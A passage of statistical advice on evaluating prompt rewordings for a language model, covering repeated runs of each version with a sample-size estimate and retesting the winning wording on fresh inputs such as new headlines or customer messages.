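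4. Run every version many times, including the original. This catches luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of negative stories from 30% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about 290 runs of each version. Rerunning the original keeps an unusually bad first result from flattering the paraphrase.

5. Test the rewording on fresh inputs. This catches remedies that suit only the prompts on which someone developed them. A person who tries twenty wordings and keeps the best will partly be selecting for luck, so the winning version needs a new test. If the remedy is a general rule, such as writing "legal case" for "lawsuit", the test needs new headlines. If it is a fixed instruction to a customer service chatbot, the test needs new customer messages. Thousands more runs on the old ones would give a precise answer about those messages and little information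 about the next customer's.
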